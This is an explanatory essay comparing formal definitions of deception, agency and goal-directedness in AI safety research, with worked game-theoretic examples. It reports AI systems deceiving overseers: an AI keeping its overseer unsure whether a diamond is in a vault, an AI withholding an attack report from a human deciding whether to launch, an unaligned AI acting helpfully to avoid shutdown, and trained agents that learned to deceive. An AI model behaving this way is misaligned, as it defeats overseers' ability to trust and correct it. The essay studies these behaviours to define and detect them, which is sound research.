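# Choosing among rival formal definitions of deception, agency and goal-directedness

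## What it means to define deception or agency formally

A formal definition of deception, agency or goal-directedness is a mathematical condition that determines whether a fully described situation counts as an instance, or to what degree. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, write such definitions for practical reasons. An engineer who wants to guarantee that a system will not learn to deceive has to define deception exactly, and an auditor who tests a system for goals of its own has to know what would count as finding one. Ordinary usage gives limited help because people usually explain deception by what the deceiver believes and intends, and researchers disagree about whether software believes or intends anything.

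Published definitions of deception do not always agree, even when the same people wrote them. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes a game called SmartVault, adapted from an example by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. An AI can see whether a diamond is in a vault. It is rewarded for predictions so precise that its human overseer cannot understand them, and would get nothing for plainly stating that the diamond is there. The overseer therefore learns nothing and has to guess at even odds. Under that paper's definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive the overseer. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) requires, among other things, that the deceiver intends to bring about the target's decision. The later paper does not discuss SmartVault, but its definition implies that the case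 is not deception, because the AI earns the same reward whatever the overseer guesses and so has no such intention.

### A definition and its verdicts

A test case is an example that fully specifies which quantities matter, how each depends on the others, who can see what, and what each party stands to gain. Applying a definition to it is then a calculation, and two competent people will get the same result. That result, the definition's verdict on the case, may be a yes or a no, as with both definitions of deception above, or a number, as with measures of how goal-directed a system is.

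Calculation inside the model cannot show whether a verdict is right. Someone has to compare the verdict with the intended concept, which is the informal notion that the definition is meant to capture.

Two definitions can each be consistent and still give opposite verdicts, because a definition adds a word to a theory without adding any facts. If the two notions are called "deception-2022" and "deception-2023", SmartVault can fall under the first and not the second without contradiction, just as a goldfish can be a pet without being a mammal. The definitions conflict when someone drops the labels and takes both to capture the same intended concept. Someone could deny that they conflict even then, since the earlier definition concerns an incentive and the later one an act. But a company that screens its systems for deception would still have to choose between them, because it would flag the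 SmartVault AI under one definition and pass it under the other.

An older example comes from the philosophy of science. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two exact versions of this idea, according to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him. Let P(H) be the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in and P(H | E) its probability afterwards. Evidence confirms a hypothesis absolutely if P(H | E) exceeds some threshold, and incrementally if P(H | E) exceeds P(H). With a threshold of 0.5, evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 confirms it only incrementally, while evidence that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8 confirms it only absolutely.

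Absolute and incremental confirmation are both consistent with the laws of probability, but mixing them led to errors. The philosopher Carl Hempel combined several plausible assumptions about confirmation and derived the absurd result that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap showed that some of these assumptions concern absolute confirmation and others incremental confirmation, and that the absurdity disappears once we keep the two apart. Carnap had also confused the two in parts of the first edition of his book. An argument that starts from one definition of deception and ends with a conclusion about another can make the same mistake.

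### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

Carnap's name for this kind of work was explication: replacing a vague concept with an exact one that is fit for a stated use. His fullest account of it is in *Logical Foundations of Probability*, from 1950. As Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, report, he set four requirements for the new concept:

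- Similarity to the old concept. People should be able to use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though Carnap allowed "considerable differences".
- Exactness. The new concept comes with explicit rules of use, for instance a definition, that connect it to other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness. The new concept figures in many general statements, which are empirical laws in the case of an empirical concept and theorems in the case of a logical one.
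- Simplicity. Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, explain that Carnap meant a simple form either for the definition or for the laws that link the concept to others. He ranked this below the rest, as a way to choose between candidates that already do well.

Carnap's stock example is the concept of fish. The everyday concept once included whales as clear cases, but zoologists replaced it with one that excludes them. Carnap labelled the new concept "piscis", which Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, gives in simplified form as "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". Carnap thought that the two concepts did not even roughly coincide, but that the zoologists were still right to make the change, because they could state more laws about piscis than about any concept closer to the old one. People can still use the old word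 in everyday speech. A more recent example, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, is the definition of "planet" that the International Astronomical Union adopted in 2006. It requires a planet to orbit the Sun, be nearly round under its own gravity, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

A clash with ordinary usage does not refute a definition by itself, but it needs a justification, which the zoologists could give by pointing to the laws their definition supported. Dutilh Novaes and Reck say that a definition overgenerates if it covers things outside the old concept and undergenerates if it leaves out things that belonged there. For anyone who thinks deception has to be intentional, the 2022 definition overgenerates on SmartVault. When Ward and colleagues published it, they noted that many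 philosophers treat deceit as intentional and called the definition's generality both a strength and a weakness. They defended it by arguing that a guarantee against deception in the broad sense gives more assurance in safety-critical uses. Their 2023 definition is closer to the philosophers' concept. The two definitions can be read as explications that give different weight to similarity with the old concept because they were meant for different uses.

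Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that an exact concept must differ somewhat from the ordinary one to be useful, since a concept that matched the old one everywhere could reveal nothing new. Every explication therefore involves a trade-off between similarity and fruitfulness. The argument seems right, but it shows only that a fruitful definition will differ somewhere from ordinary usage. Judging whether a particular difference is fruitful requires looking at what people have managed to prove, predict or build with the definition.

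The philosopher P. F. Strawson raised a more basic objection, that explication changes the subject. If someone is puzzled by an everyday concept, an exact replacement designed for science does not resolve the puzzle. Carnap answered that no sharp line separates everyday from scientific language, and that people often misjudge how well they understand their own words. Schroeder and Preston think this answer fails. They argue that if the new concept differs considerably from the old one, a proof about the new one does not settle the original question, and if the two are very close, the replacement gains nothing. The second point looks weak for engineering purposes, because calculation requires exact concepts. The first should worry anyone who proves a theorem about deception-2022 and then tells the public that a system "does not deceive", because the public will understand "deceive" in its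 everyday sense.

Carnap held that because the old concept is vague, a replacement can be more or less satisfactory but cannot be right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that several explications of one concept can exist side by side for different purposes. Mathematicians sometimes avoid this problem because they agree on the one thing the new concept has to do. W. V. Quine's example, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates, is the ordered pair (x, y). The definition just has to ensure that two pairs are equal only when their first members are equal and their second members are equal. Kazimierz Kuratowski's definition, which turns the pair into the set {{x}, {x, y}}, does this. It also makes {x} an element of the pair, which isn't required but doesn't bother mathematicians. By contrast, people disagree about what a definition of deception has to do, and its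 side effects change whether cases they care about count as deception.

This makes the preparatory work more important than it looks. Carnap wanted people to clarify the old concept before they replaced it. Brun describes doing this by listing cases where the concept clearly applies and cases where it clearly does not, in ordinary words and without yet borrowing from the new theory. Ward and colleagues do some of this in their 2023 paper. They argue that a tennis umpire who honestly misjudges a ball misleads the player but does not deceive them, and that any definition should respect that. Dutilh Novaes and Reck give an example of what happens when the old concept isn't clarified first. In 1990 the philosopher John Etchemendy attacked Alfred Tarski's formal definition of logical consequence for failing to capture the "intuitive notion", without spelling out what that notion was, and the debate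 that followed suffered as a result.

Judgements about cases can also be revised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a method, familiar from John Rawls's moral philosophy, in which people adjust general principles and particular judgements until the two agree. By this method, an unacceptable verdict is a reason to change a definition, unless the definition does so well elsewhere that it makes more sense to give up the judgement.

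### The formal tools, with a mouse

Recent definitions of deception and agency share a small set of tools from causal modelling and game theory. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) introduces much of this set through the example of a mouse looking for cheese. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

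Call the mouse's choice D, its final position X, and its payoff U, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The causal graph is

D → X → U

where an arrow stands for direct causal influence. There is no arrow from D to U, because the choice affects the payoff only through where the mouse ends up. D is a decision variable, X a chance variable and U a utility variable. The model fixes how chance and utility variables depend on whatever points into them. It leaves the decision open, and the agent fills the gap with a policy, a rule by which its decision depends on what it observes. An arrow into a decision variable shows something the agent can observe before choosing. This mouse observes nothing, so its policy is just a probability of going right.

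Expected utility is the average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

The best policy is always to go right, and any mixture of the two does worse.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts the arrows that normally lead into it in the causal graph. This differs from observing the variable's value. Suppose a mouse tosses a fair coin to choose between a left and a right square, but sometimes slips onto the other one. If an onlooker sees the mouse on the right-hand square, the probability that it chose right is 0.75, since it probably did not slip. If the onlooker places the mouse there instead, its position carries no information about its choice, and the probability stays at 0.5.

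One can also intervene on how the world works, and the effect depends on whether the mouse learns of the change before it settles on a policy. Suppose the probability that the cheese is on the right is changed from 0.9 to 0.1. If the mouse learns of this beforehand, it switches to going left and its expected utility is again 0.70. If the change comes after it has settled on a policy, it keeps going right and its expected utility is 0.30. Kenton and colleagues base their adaptation test for agency on the first kind of change. Under their test, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently.

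If we now draw the location of the cheese as its own chance variable, with an arrow to the mouse's decision, the mouse sees the cheese before choosing. It goes towards the cheese every time and expects 0.75. The gain over 0.70 is small, but the mouse now goes left one time in ten, whereas it never does when it can't see the cheese. Both definitions of deception by Ward and colleagues use this kind of comparison to test whether the target of the possible deception would act differently if it could see the fact in question.

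The later of those definitions uses a structural causal game, which is a causal graph with chance, decision and utility variables, in which agents choose how their decisions depend on what they observe. "Structural" means that all the randomness is in separate background variables. For the mouse, one such variable records whether the ice makes it slip this time, and once that is fixed, its choice determines its position. This lets one work out what would have happened in a particular run if the mouse had chosen differently. Suppose the cheese was on the right and the mouse chose right, slipped and went hungry. With the slip held fixed, it would have eaten if it had chosen left, because it would have slipped to the right, even though left was the worse choice beforehand. The 2022 definition uses a similar model, the multi-agent influence model, which leaves the randomness inside the variables.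 One can rewrite its examples as structural causal games without changing the story.

Deception involves two agents, and the best policy for each can depend on the other's policy. In a two-agent version of the mouse example, a keeper decides where to put the cheese. Neither sees the other's choice, and the keeper gets 1 whenever the mouse eats. If the keeper always puts the cheese on the right and the mouse always goes right, each expects 0.75, and either would drop to 0.25 by switching sides alone. These policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Another equilibrium is for both to always choose left. A third is for both to choose by fair coin toss, in which case each expects 0.5 and neither can change that alone. If the keeper wanted the mouse to starve, the coin tosses would be the only equilibrium.

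Even this game has three equilibria, and a definition that refers to an equilibrium can give different verdicts at different equilibria of the same game. In an example from Ward and colleagues, an AI can pass an intelligence report to a human or withhold it. When the report is equally likely to predict an attack or no attack, the AI is indifferent, and under their 2022 definition it has an incentive to deceive at some equilibria but not at others. A test case is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the equilibrium or the verdict is the same at all of them, as it is in SmartVault.

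### The order of work

Anyone choosing among definitions should first write them in a common form, because two papers can seem to disagree when they have only modelled the same scenario differently. Structural causal games work for most definitions of deception. The next step is to apply every definition to the same test cases and note which cases they classify differently.

Once a definition has been tested on individual cases, the next step is to prove theorems about it. A theorem covers every game of a given kind, which a list of examples cannot do, but it shows only what follows from the definition, not whether the definition captures the intended concept. If a case or theorem leads to a verdict that nobody would accept, researchers need to revise the definition and recheck the earlier cases, because a clause added to fix one case can produce the wrong verdict in another.

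Comparing verdicts with people's ratings and trying the definitions on real AI systems take more work than checks on paper, so it makes sense to save them for candidates that have passed those checks. These tests can still rule out a promising definition, for example if it needs a quantity that nobody can measure in a language model. The decision comes last because it depends on the use. An auditor who must not miss a misleading system may be content to count SmartVault as deception, while an investigator who has to accuse someone of deceiving a customer will probably want the definition to require intent.

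## Running two definitions of deception on the same games

The two definitions by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli both apply when a signaller, S, makes a decision that affects what a target, T, sees before T makes its own decision. Because the 2022 definition concerns an incentive at an equilibrium and the 2023 definition concerns an act, we can compare them by counting a game as meeting the 2023 definition if S deceives T on at least some of the occasions that can arise at that equilibrium.

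### The definitions in full

In 2022, Ward and colleagues built up the incentive to deceive in steps:

- **Influence.** S has an incentive to influence a variable if S could switch to a policy that serves it worse, and the variable would then come out differently whichever best response T made to the switch.
- **Signalling.** S has an incentive to signal a fact to T if it has an incentive to influence T's decision, but would have none in an altered game where T sees the fact for itself.
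- **Deception.** S has an incentive to deceive T about the fact if it has an incentive to signal it, and T's actual decision differs from the one T would make if it saw the fact while S kept to its policy.

This definition is behavioural, since it refers to no belief-like or desire-like state inside the deceiver. "Signalling" is a slightly odd name, because an incentive to keep T from learning something also counts. "Differs" is meant strictly, so two decisions count as the same only if the probability of a difference is zero. This strictness matters a great deal in games that contain honest mistakes.

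The 2023 definition follows the philosopher Thomas Carson. According to Ward and colleagues, S deceives T about a claim if

- S intends to bring about T's decision,
- T believes the claim, and the claim is false, and
- S does not believe the claim.

Both belief and intention are defined by behaviour here. An agent has a functional belief in a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim were true, and would act differently if it knew the claim were false. To test for this, we let the agent see whether the claim is true, as with the mouse that could see the cheese, and compare what it would then do with what it does now. Ward and colleagues note that philosophers would call this acceptance rather than belief, and argue that acceptance is what matters when agents try to influence each other's behaviour.

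An agent intends to influence a variable if it made its decision in order to have that influence, and so would have decided differently had the effect already been in place. It intends to bring about only the best outcome it could get for that variable. This definition extends the one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which compares the agent's action with a chosen set of alternatives and requires only that one of them would be at least as good as that action if the effect were already in place.

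### The war game

In the war game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. S knows its type and T does not. S either defends or retreats, and T sees the choice and decides whether to attack. T gains 1 if it attacks a weak S or leaves a strong S alone, and nothing otherwise. S gains 2 if T does not attack, and S also gains 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

Ward and colleagues look at the equilibrium where S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. S's payoffs are then:

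- strong: 3 for defending, 0 for retreating
- weak: 2 for defending, 1 for retreating

S does better by defending whether it is strong or weak. Since both types defend, T learns nothing about S's type from the defence and does best to hold back, which is right nine times out of ten. S averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. If S honestly defended when strong and retreated when weak, it would average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The bluff therefore raises S's average payoff by only 0.1, and it lowers T's by the same amount, since T would be right every time against an honest signaller.

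Under the 2022 definition, S has an incentive to influence T's decision, because under the honest policy S would do worse and T would attack whenever S is weak. If T could see S's type, it would attack only when S is weak, whatever S did, so S could not influence its decision. T's actual decision differs from the one it would make with that information in one game out of ten. S therefore has an incentive to deceive T about its type. The 2022 paper does not include the war game, but it reaches the same conclusion about a similar game, in which an unaligned AI acts helpfully so that its overseer will not shut it down.

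S also deceives T under the 2023 definition, as the 2023 paper shows. T never attacks, which is how it would act if it knew S were strong, and it would attack if it knew S were weak. So T believes that S is strong, and this is false one time in ten. S intends T not to attack, because if T were certain not to attack anyway, S would switch to the honest policy, which would then earn 3 every time. It remains to show that S does not itself believe that it is strong.

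The game also has an equilibrium that the paper does not discuss, in which S always retreats and T attacks only if S defends. A weak S then does exactly what an honest weak S would do, yet T still takes it to be strong, because most of the signallers it sees retreating are strong. The 2022 definition again yields an incentive to deceive. The 2023 verdict depends on whether intention belongs to S's whole policy or to its decision in a single play of the game, and the definition's wording does not settle which. The difference matters because, if T were certain not to attack, a strong S would change its behaviour but a weak S would not.

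### A signaller with no beliefs about itself

S sees its own type before it acts, but when it always defends, it has no functional belief about that type. To believe a claim, S would have to act differently if the claim were false, and S would defend whether it knew it was strong or knew it was weak. S therefore does not believe it is the type it is, whether strong or weak. Ward and colleagues rely on this lack of belief to complete their verdict.

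The verdict seems right, but the reason for it is strange. In everyday terms, a weak S that bluffs knows that it is weak. Yet under the functional definition of belief, S has no belief about its own type even though it has observed it, while T has a belief about S's type despite having only acted on probabilities.

This can lead to wrong verdicts. Ward and colleagues require that S not believe the claim, in order to excuse honest mistakes, but a signaller that always acts the same way can never be excused this way. Suppose S judges its own type with 99% rather than perfect accuracy. Always defending is still its best policy. Occasionally a weak S will mistake itself for strong, defend, and leave T with the same false impression. Most people would probably say that S and T share a mistake. Under the 2023 definition, S deceives T, because S always defends, so its behaviour reveals no belief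 that could excuse it.

The test for intention already relies on evidence that S keeps track of its type. In that test, S would switch to the honest policy if T were certain not to attack, and S could not follow the honest policy without knowing whether it was strong. A looser standard for belief could take this evidence into account. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses a standard on which a system has a belief to the extent that modelling it as an agent with that belief helps to predict its behaviour. If the predictions cover what S would do under other circumstances, S plausibly has a belief about its type. However, someone has to decide which circumstances to include. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

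### Misleading as a side effect, and withholding a report

In SmartVault, the case from the previous section, an AI earns its reward for predictions too precise for its overseer to understand. Under the 2022 definition, the AI's incentive to deceive follows from three facts. If the AI made a plain statement about the diamond, it would lose its reward and the overseer would guess right every time. An overseer who could see into the vault would also guess right every time, whatever the AI did. The actual overseer guesses wrong half the time.

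Under the 2023 definition, the game meets every condition for deception except intention. An overseer who guesses "diamond" counts as believing the diamond is there, because they act as though they knew it was there and would guess otherwise if they knew it was gone. The AI does not believe this in the functional sense, because it makes the same sort of prediction either way. The intention condition fails because the AI earns the same reward whatever the overseer guesses.

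The revealing/denying game separates the definitions more subtly. S is an AI in a nuclear command system, and T is a human who decides whether to launch. An intelligence report predicts an incoming attack with probability p, and otherwise predicts none. S cannot read the report but decides whether T sees it. S gains 1 if T holds fire and loses 1 if T launches. T gains 1 by launching if the report predicts an attack or by holding fire if it predicts none, and loses 1 otherwise.

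Suppose p is 0.7. Without the report, T would launch, so S does best to pass it on. That gives S an expected utility of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, compared with −1 for withholding it. T then acts on the report and has no false belief, and S's choice doesn't count as deception under either definition.

If p is 0.3, T would hold fire without the report. S therefore withholds it and gets 1 for certain, whereas passing it on would give S 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. Three times in ten, T holds fire even though the report predicts an attack. Ward and colleagues found in 2022 that S has an incentive to deceive T whenever p is below 0.5, though strictly p must also be above zero.

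Under the 2023 definition, T acts as though the report predicts no attack and would launch if it knew otherwise, so T has a false belief three times in ten. Whether S intends T to hold fire is less clear. If T were certain to hold fire anyway, S would be indifferent between passing on the report and withholding it. Read literally, the 2023 definition requires that S would then have decided otherwise, which indifference does not guarantee. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version requires only that passing on the report would be at least as good, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) likewise requires only that the alternative become "just as good". On that reading, S intends T to hold fire.

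Whether S deceives then depends on a small difference in wording. The 2023 definition requires that S *does not believe* the claim. S meets this condition because it would still withhold the report if it knew that the report predicted an attack, so S deceives under this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, which requires the deceiver to know or believe that the claim is *false*. S has not read the report and has no belief that it predicts an attack, so S does not deceive under the traditional definition.

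Philosophers have debated the same difference using an example about a bridge. Michael convinces Gertrude that a bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Carson's definition counts this as deception and the traditional one does not. James Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, does not find the example decisive. It seems natural to blame Michael for something like deception, since he vouched for a bridge he knew nothing about. The AI only withholds a document, without vouching for anything.

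The case against S is even weaker if we use the everyday sense of belief. If p is 0.01 and S knows the odds, S is 99% sure that the report predicts no attack, and most people would say that S believes it. Carson's definition, taken in its ordinary sense, would then clear S of deception, but the functional version would not.

Someone could also object that S only leaves T uninformed. Mahon draws a similar distinction between a person who does not know the capital of Estonia and one who thinks it is Riga, and keeping someone uninformed is arguably not deceiving them. Functional belief can hardly capture this distinction when T has only two options. T has to launch or hold fire, and either choice matches what T would do if it knew something. The same is true of the SmartVault overseer, who is counted as having a belief even when it decides by coin toss.

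### Honest mistakes

In 2023, Ward and colleagues introduced two cases to show that their new definition does not count innocent errors as deception. In one, a submarine honestly tells another where a minefield is, but noise in the channel garbles the message and the second submarine forms a false belief. The other involves the mistaken tennis umpire from the previous section, whose view of the ball is 99% accurate.

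Functional belief works well for the umpire. He calls "in" because he saw the ball land in, and he would call "out" if he knew it was out. He therefore believes what he tells the player, so he is not deceiving the player. The submarine case needs a different explanation, because S knows the true location and does not share T's mistake. S is not deceiving T because of the rule that an agent intends only the best outcome it could get. S wants to influence where T goes, but it wants T to go the right way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the same point with a doctor who operates on a patient with lung cancer. The doctor means to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails.

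The authors give no payoffs for these cases, but the 2022 definition needs them. Suppose the minefield is equally likely to lie east or west, noise reverses the message one time in ten, and each submarine gets 1 if T acts on the true location and 0 otherwise. If S reports truthfully and T trusts what it receives, each expects 0.9, and this is an equilibrium. Always sending "east" would reduce S's expected utility to 0.5 and change what T does. If T could see the minefield, it would act correctly whatever S sent. T's actual decision differs from this one time in ten, when noise reverses the message.

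S therefore has an incentive to deceive an ally whose interests are identical to its own. This would still be true if noise reversed one message in a million. Likewise, if the umpire and the player both gain when the player acts on the truth, the umpire's 1% error rate is enough to give him an incentive to deceive.

The submarine game has another equilibrium, in which S always sends "east" and T ignores it. Every policy serves S equally badly here, so S has no worse policy to switch to and no incentive to influence T. Under the 2022 definition, a submarine therefore has an incentive to deceive its ally when it gets the ally to safety nine times in ten, but not when it communicates nothing.

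One could try to avoid this by comparing only how often T makes each decision, not whether it makes the same one each time. T goes east half the time with or without the noise, so the submarine would pass. But a SmartVault overseer who guesses by coin toss says "diamond" half the time, as would one who could see into the vault. The looser comparison would therefore no longer give the authors' own verdict on SmartVault at that equilibrium.

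In 2022 Ward and colleagues suggested a different way to narrow the definition. They distinguished a truthful agent, which accurately signals the facts, from an honest one, which accurately signals its own observations. Their definition uses truthfulness. They point out that using honesty instead would exclude the revealing/denying game, because S never sees the report. The umpire would also no longer count as deceptive, because the player acts just as if he had seen what the umpire saw. The submarine would still count as deceptive, because it observed the true location and failed to communicate it.

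### The verdicts side by side

The 2022 definition covers more than the 2023 one in all the disagreements so far, but not in every game. Suppose that in the war game S can also pay T a tribute. Paying costs S 3, and T gains an extra 2 if it takes the money and does not attack. S never pays, because even a weak S would rather face an attack. S still defends every time, T still takes it to be strong, and this is still deception under the 2023 definition.

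Under the 2022 definition, the incentive to deceive disappears. If T could see that S was weak, S could still change T's decision by paying. Paying would be a bad policy, but an influence incentive only requires that some worse policy would change what T does. S would therefore still have an incentive to influence T even if T knew its type, so it has no signalling incentive and no incentive to deceive. Ward and colleagues noted the underlying difficulty in 2022, writing that when influence serves a double purpose, it is unclear how to separate the incentives without modelling beliefs explicitly. The problem arises easily, since the option of paying tribute removes the incentive to deceive under this definition even if S never pays.

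In the table, "authors" marks a verdict that Ward and colleagues state, and "derived" marks one that follows from applying the definition to the game. The derived verdicts for the submarine and umpire assume that S and T have the same interests and that T relies on what S tells it.

| Test case | 2022: incentive to deceive? | 2023: deception? |
|---|---|---|
| War game, S always defends | Yes (derived) | Yes, when S is weak (authors) |
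| War game with an unused tribute | No (derived) | Yes, when S is weak (derived) |
| SmartVault | Yes (authors) | No (derived) |
| Revealing/denying, p below 0.5 | Yes (authors) | Yes, when the report predicts an attack (derived); no if S has to believe the claim false |
| Revealing/denying, p above 0.5 | No (authors) | No (derived) |
| Honest submarine, noisy channel | Yes (derived) | No (authors) |
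| Mistaken umpire | Yes (derived) | No (authors) |

### Whether deceiving requires intent

Philosophers disagree about intent too. The dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. Mahon objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this is far too broad. By that definition, a white object deceives us if it looks red in a certain light, and a speaker who announces a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, deceives a listener who thinks of C. S. Lewis. Mahon, Carson and many others therefore hold that deceiving is intentional, and use "mislead" for the wider category.

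Others accept unintended deception. Under Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's definition, the broadest in the entry, deceiving someone means causing or allowing them to acquire or keep a false belief, or to lose or miss a true one. This is probably the philosophical definition closest to the 2022 one, and it covers the SmartVault overseer, who misses a true belief because of what the AI does. Alfred Mele defended unintended deception with an example in which he told his son that some keys were on his desk, wrongly thinking they were. He concluded that he had deceived his son without meaning to.

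Vladimir Krstić's *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) takes a position between these. Krstić thinks Mele merely made a mistake, and that nobody deceives by mistake. But animals and plants deceive, and most cannot form intentions. Some female fireflies imitate the mating signal of another genus and eat the males that respond. On Krstić's account, this is deception because the behaviour has the function of misleading, meaning roughly that it persists because it misleads. People can do the same without realising it. One of Krstić's examples is a television presenter who wears make-up to look younger and never thinks of it as misleading anyone. *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) extends Krstić's account to people who deceive themselves.

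A defender of the traditional view can reply that the presenter misleads without deceiving, and it is hard to see what could settle that except a preference about how to use the word. Krstić's proposal is more useful as a test for the disputed games. Neither the umpire's calls nor the submarine's messages persist because they mislead. The SmartVault AI's predictions don't either, since they are rewarded for precision whether or not the overseer is confused. So someone who drops the requirement of intent can still reject the 2022 verdict on all three. (The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also drops intent, but requires that the false beliefs benefit the signaller.) To accept the 2022 verdict on the umpire, one has to side with Mele and count plain accidents as deception.

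Ward and colleagues, however, argued for the 2022 definition because a broad standard gives assurance, not because it matched ordinary usage. They also warned that a system could pass a standard based on honesty by manipulating its own beliefs and then reporting them accurately.

This argument is convincing for SmartVault. Someone who relies on an AI to guard a diamond needs to know whether the diamond is there, and the AI's motives make little difference to that. The argument is much weaker for the submarine. If any chance of error counts, almost every useful but fallible source of information will fail, so an engineer would learn little from the test. The tribute game raises a worse problem, because a signaller that bluffs whenever it is weak passes, and missed bluffs are worse than false alarms in a definition meant to provide assurance.

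### Computing the later definition

The 2023 definition looks harder to apply because it requires establishing beliefs and intentions, but a program can do this in small games. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) presents one that checks every setting of a game, meaning every combination of chance events. In each setting, it works out whether S intends T's decision, whether S and T believe the claim, and whether the claim is true. It reports deception if all the requirements hold in any setting. Because it checks every setting, it reports deception exactly when the definition is met.

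The researchers ran the check on the war game and on a second game, in which T bets on which of three numbers has come up. S knows the number and usually gains when T is right, but one time in ten S would gain more by getting T to bet on a wrong one. In both games, an AI trained without restrictions learned to deceive. When the researchers used the check during training to reject deceptive policies, the AI learned the best honest policy instead.

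The check compares S's policy with a reference policy, which stands for what S might have done otherwise, and the choice of reference can change the result. For the war game, Sahbane and colleagues used the honest policy. If T were certain not to attack, honesty would earn S 3 and bluffing 2.9, so S would have reason to switch to honesty, and the check finds that S intends T to hold back. If the only reference had been "always retreat", switching would earn S 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1 with T certain not to attack. S would have no reason to switch, so the program would find no intention and classify the bluff as honest.

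The exhaustive search also limits the method to small games. The war game has two settings and the betting game has six, but a game with 30 independent yes-or-no chance events has over a billion. Sahbane and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of settings in larger games, but the program could then miss some cases. They also kept T's policy fixed and used games with a single round. Over several rounds, a target that has caught S bluffing once may stop believing it.

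## Checking definitions of deception against people's ratings

Ward and colleagues tested their definitions on cases they had picked themselves, against verdicts that seemed right to them and to some philosophers. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) tested a different definition by asking 50 people how deceptive various speakers were.

### Deception as a loss to the listener

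Their main example is a house sale. Sam, the seller, describes some of the house's features, and Luca decides whether to go and see it. They argue that counting Sam's false statements would be a poor measure of deception. Sam has to omit some details, and a true statement can mislead. A false statement can even bring Luca's beliefs closer to the truth, or lead Luca to a better choice.

They therefore look at how the listener fares. In the terms used so far, a signaller S deceives a target T to the degree that T ends up worse off than if it had acted on its prior beliefs, the ones it held before S communicated. The measure is called regret:

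Regret(s) = Σₜ E[r(s, aₜ⁰)] − Σₜ E[r(s, aₜ)]

Here s is the true state of the world, r is T's reward, aₜ⁰ is the action T would take at step t given its prior beliefs, and aₜ is the action T takes after hearing from S. E is the average over S's possible messages and T's possible choices, with s held fixed. S is deceptive if regret is positive, neutral if it is zero and altruistic if it is negative.

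The published formula has the two sums in the opposite order, which makes regret positive when T *gains* from listening. This contradicts the accompanying text, where Abdulhai and colleagues call a speaker deceptive for lowering the listener's reward, so the version above follows the text.

The reward can be task reward (such as how well the house suits Luca), the accuracy of T's beliefs, or a mix of the two. The choice of reward matters a lot, as does the assumption about how T interprets what it hears. The paper suggests assuming a naive listener, who does not suspect deception.

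### Regret in the games so far

In the war game, S is strong nine times in ten. T holds back whether it acts on its prior beliefs or after S defends, and earns 0.9 on average either way. Task regret is therefore zero and S is neutral, although under the 2023 definition S deceives T whenever S is weak.

Belief regret depends on how T interprets the defence. If T knows that both types defend, its belief does not change and regret is again zero. Suppose instead that T naively takes a defence as proof of strength, and we measure accuracy by the probability T gives to the truth. When S is weak, that probability falls from 0.1 to 0, so regret is 0.1 and S counts as deceptive. When S is strong, it rises from 0.9 to 1, so regret is −0.1. Averaged over both types, regret is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.08, so a policy of bluffing whenever weak counts as altruistic.

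Task regret of zero is to be expected at a Nash equilibrium, where T's policy is a best response to S's. T can always ignore the signal and act on its prior. If that prior matches the real frequencies, T cannot do worse on average by listening, so average task regret is never positive. Under this definition, deception can occur only where T misjudges S, or in particular states where the signal happens to lead T to a worse choice. The definition is therefore a poor fit for games between players who understand each other, which is why the paper needs the naive listener.

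One could measure regret against a different baseline. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) also uses regret to measure how much deception harms its victim, but compares the victim's decision with that of a more sophisticated reasoner who can see through the bluff. This doesn't help in the war game, because a T that sees through the bluff learns only that defending reveals nothing, and still doesn't attack. If the baseline is instead an honest signaller, T loses 0.1 from the bluff. But an honesty baseline also classifies the SmartVault AI as deceptive, because a plain statement would have let the overseer guess right every time.

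With the prior as baseline, SmartVault and the AI that withholds the intelligence report both score zero, because neither changes the human's beliefs. In general, with this baseline, S cannot deceive by silence unless T draws some conclusion from the silence.

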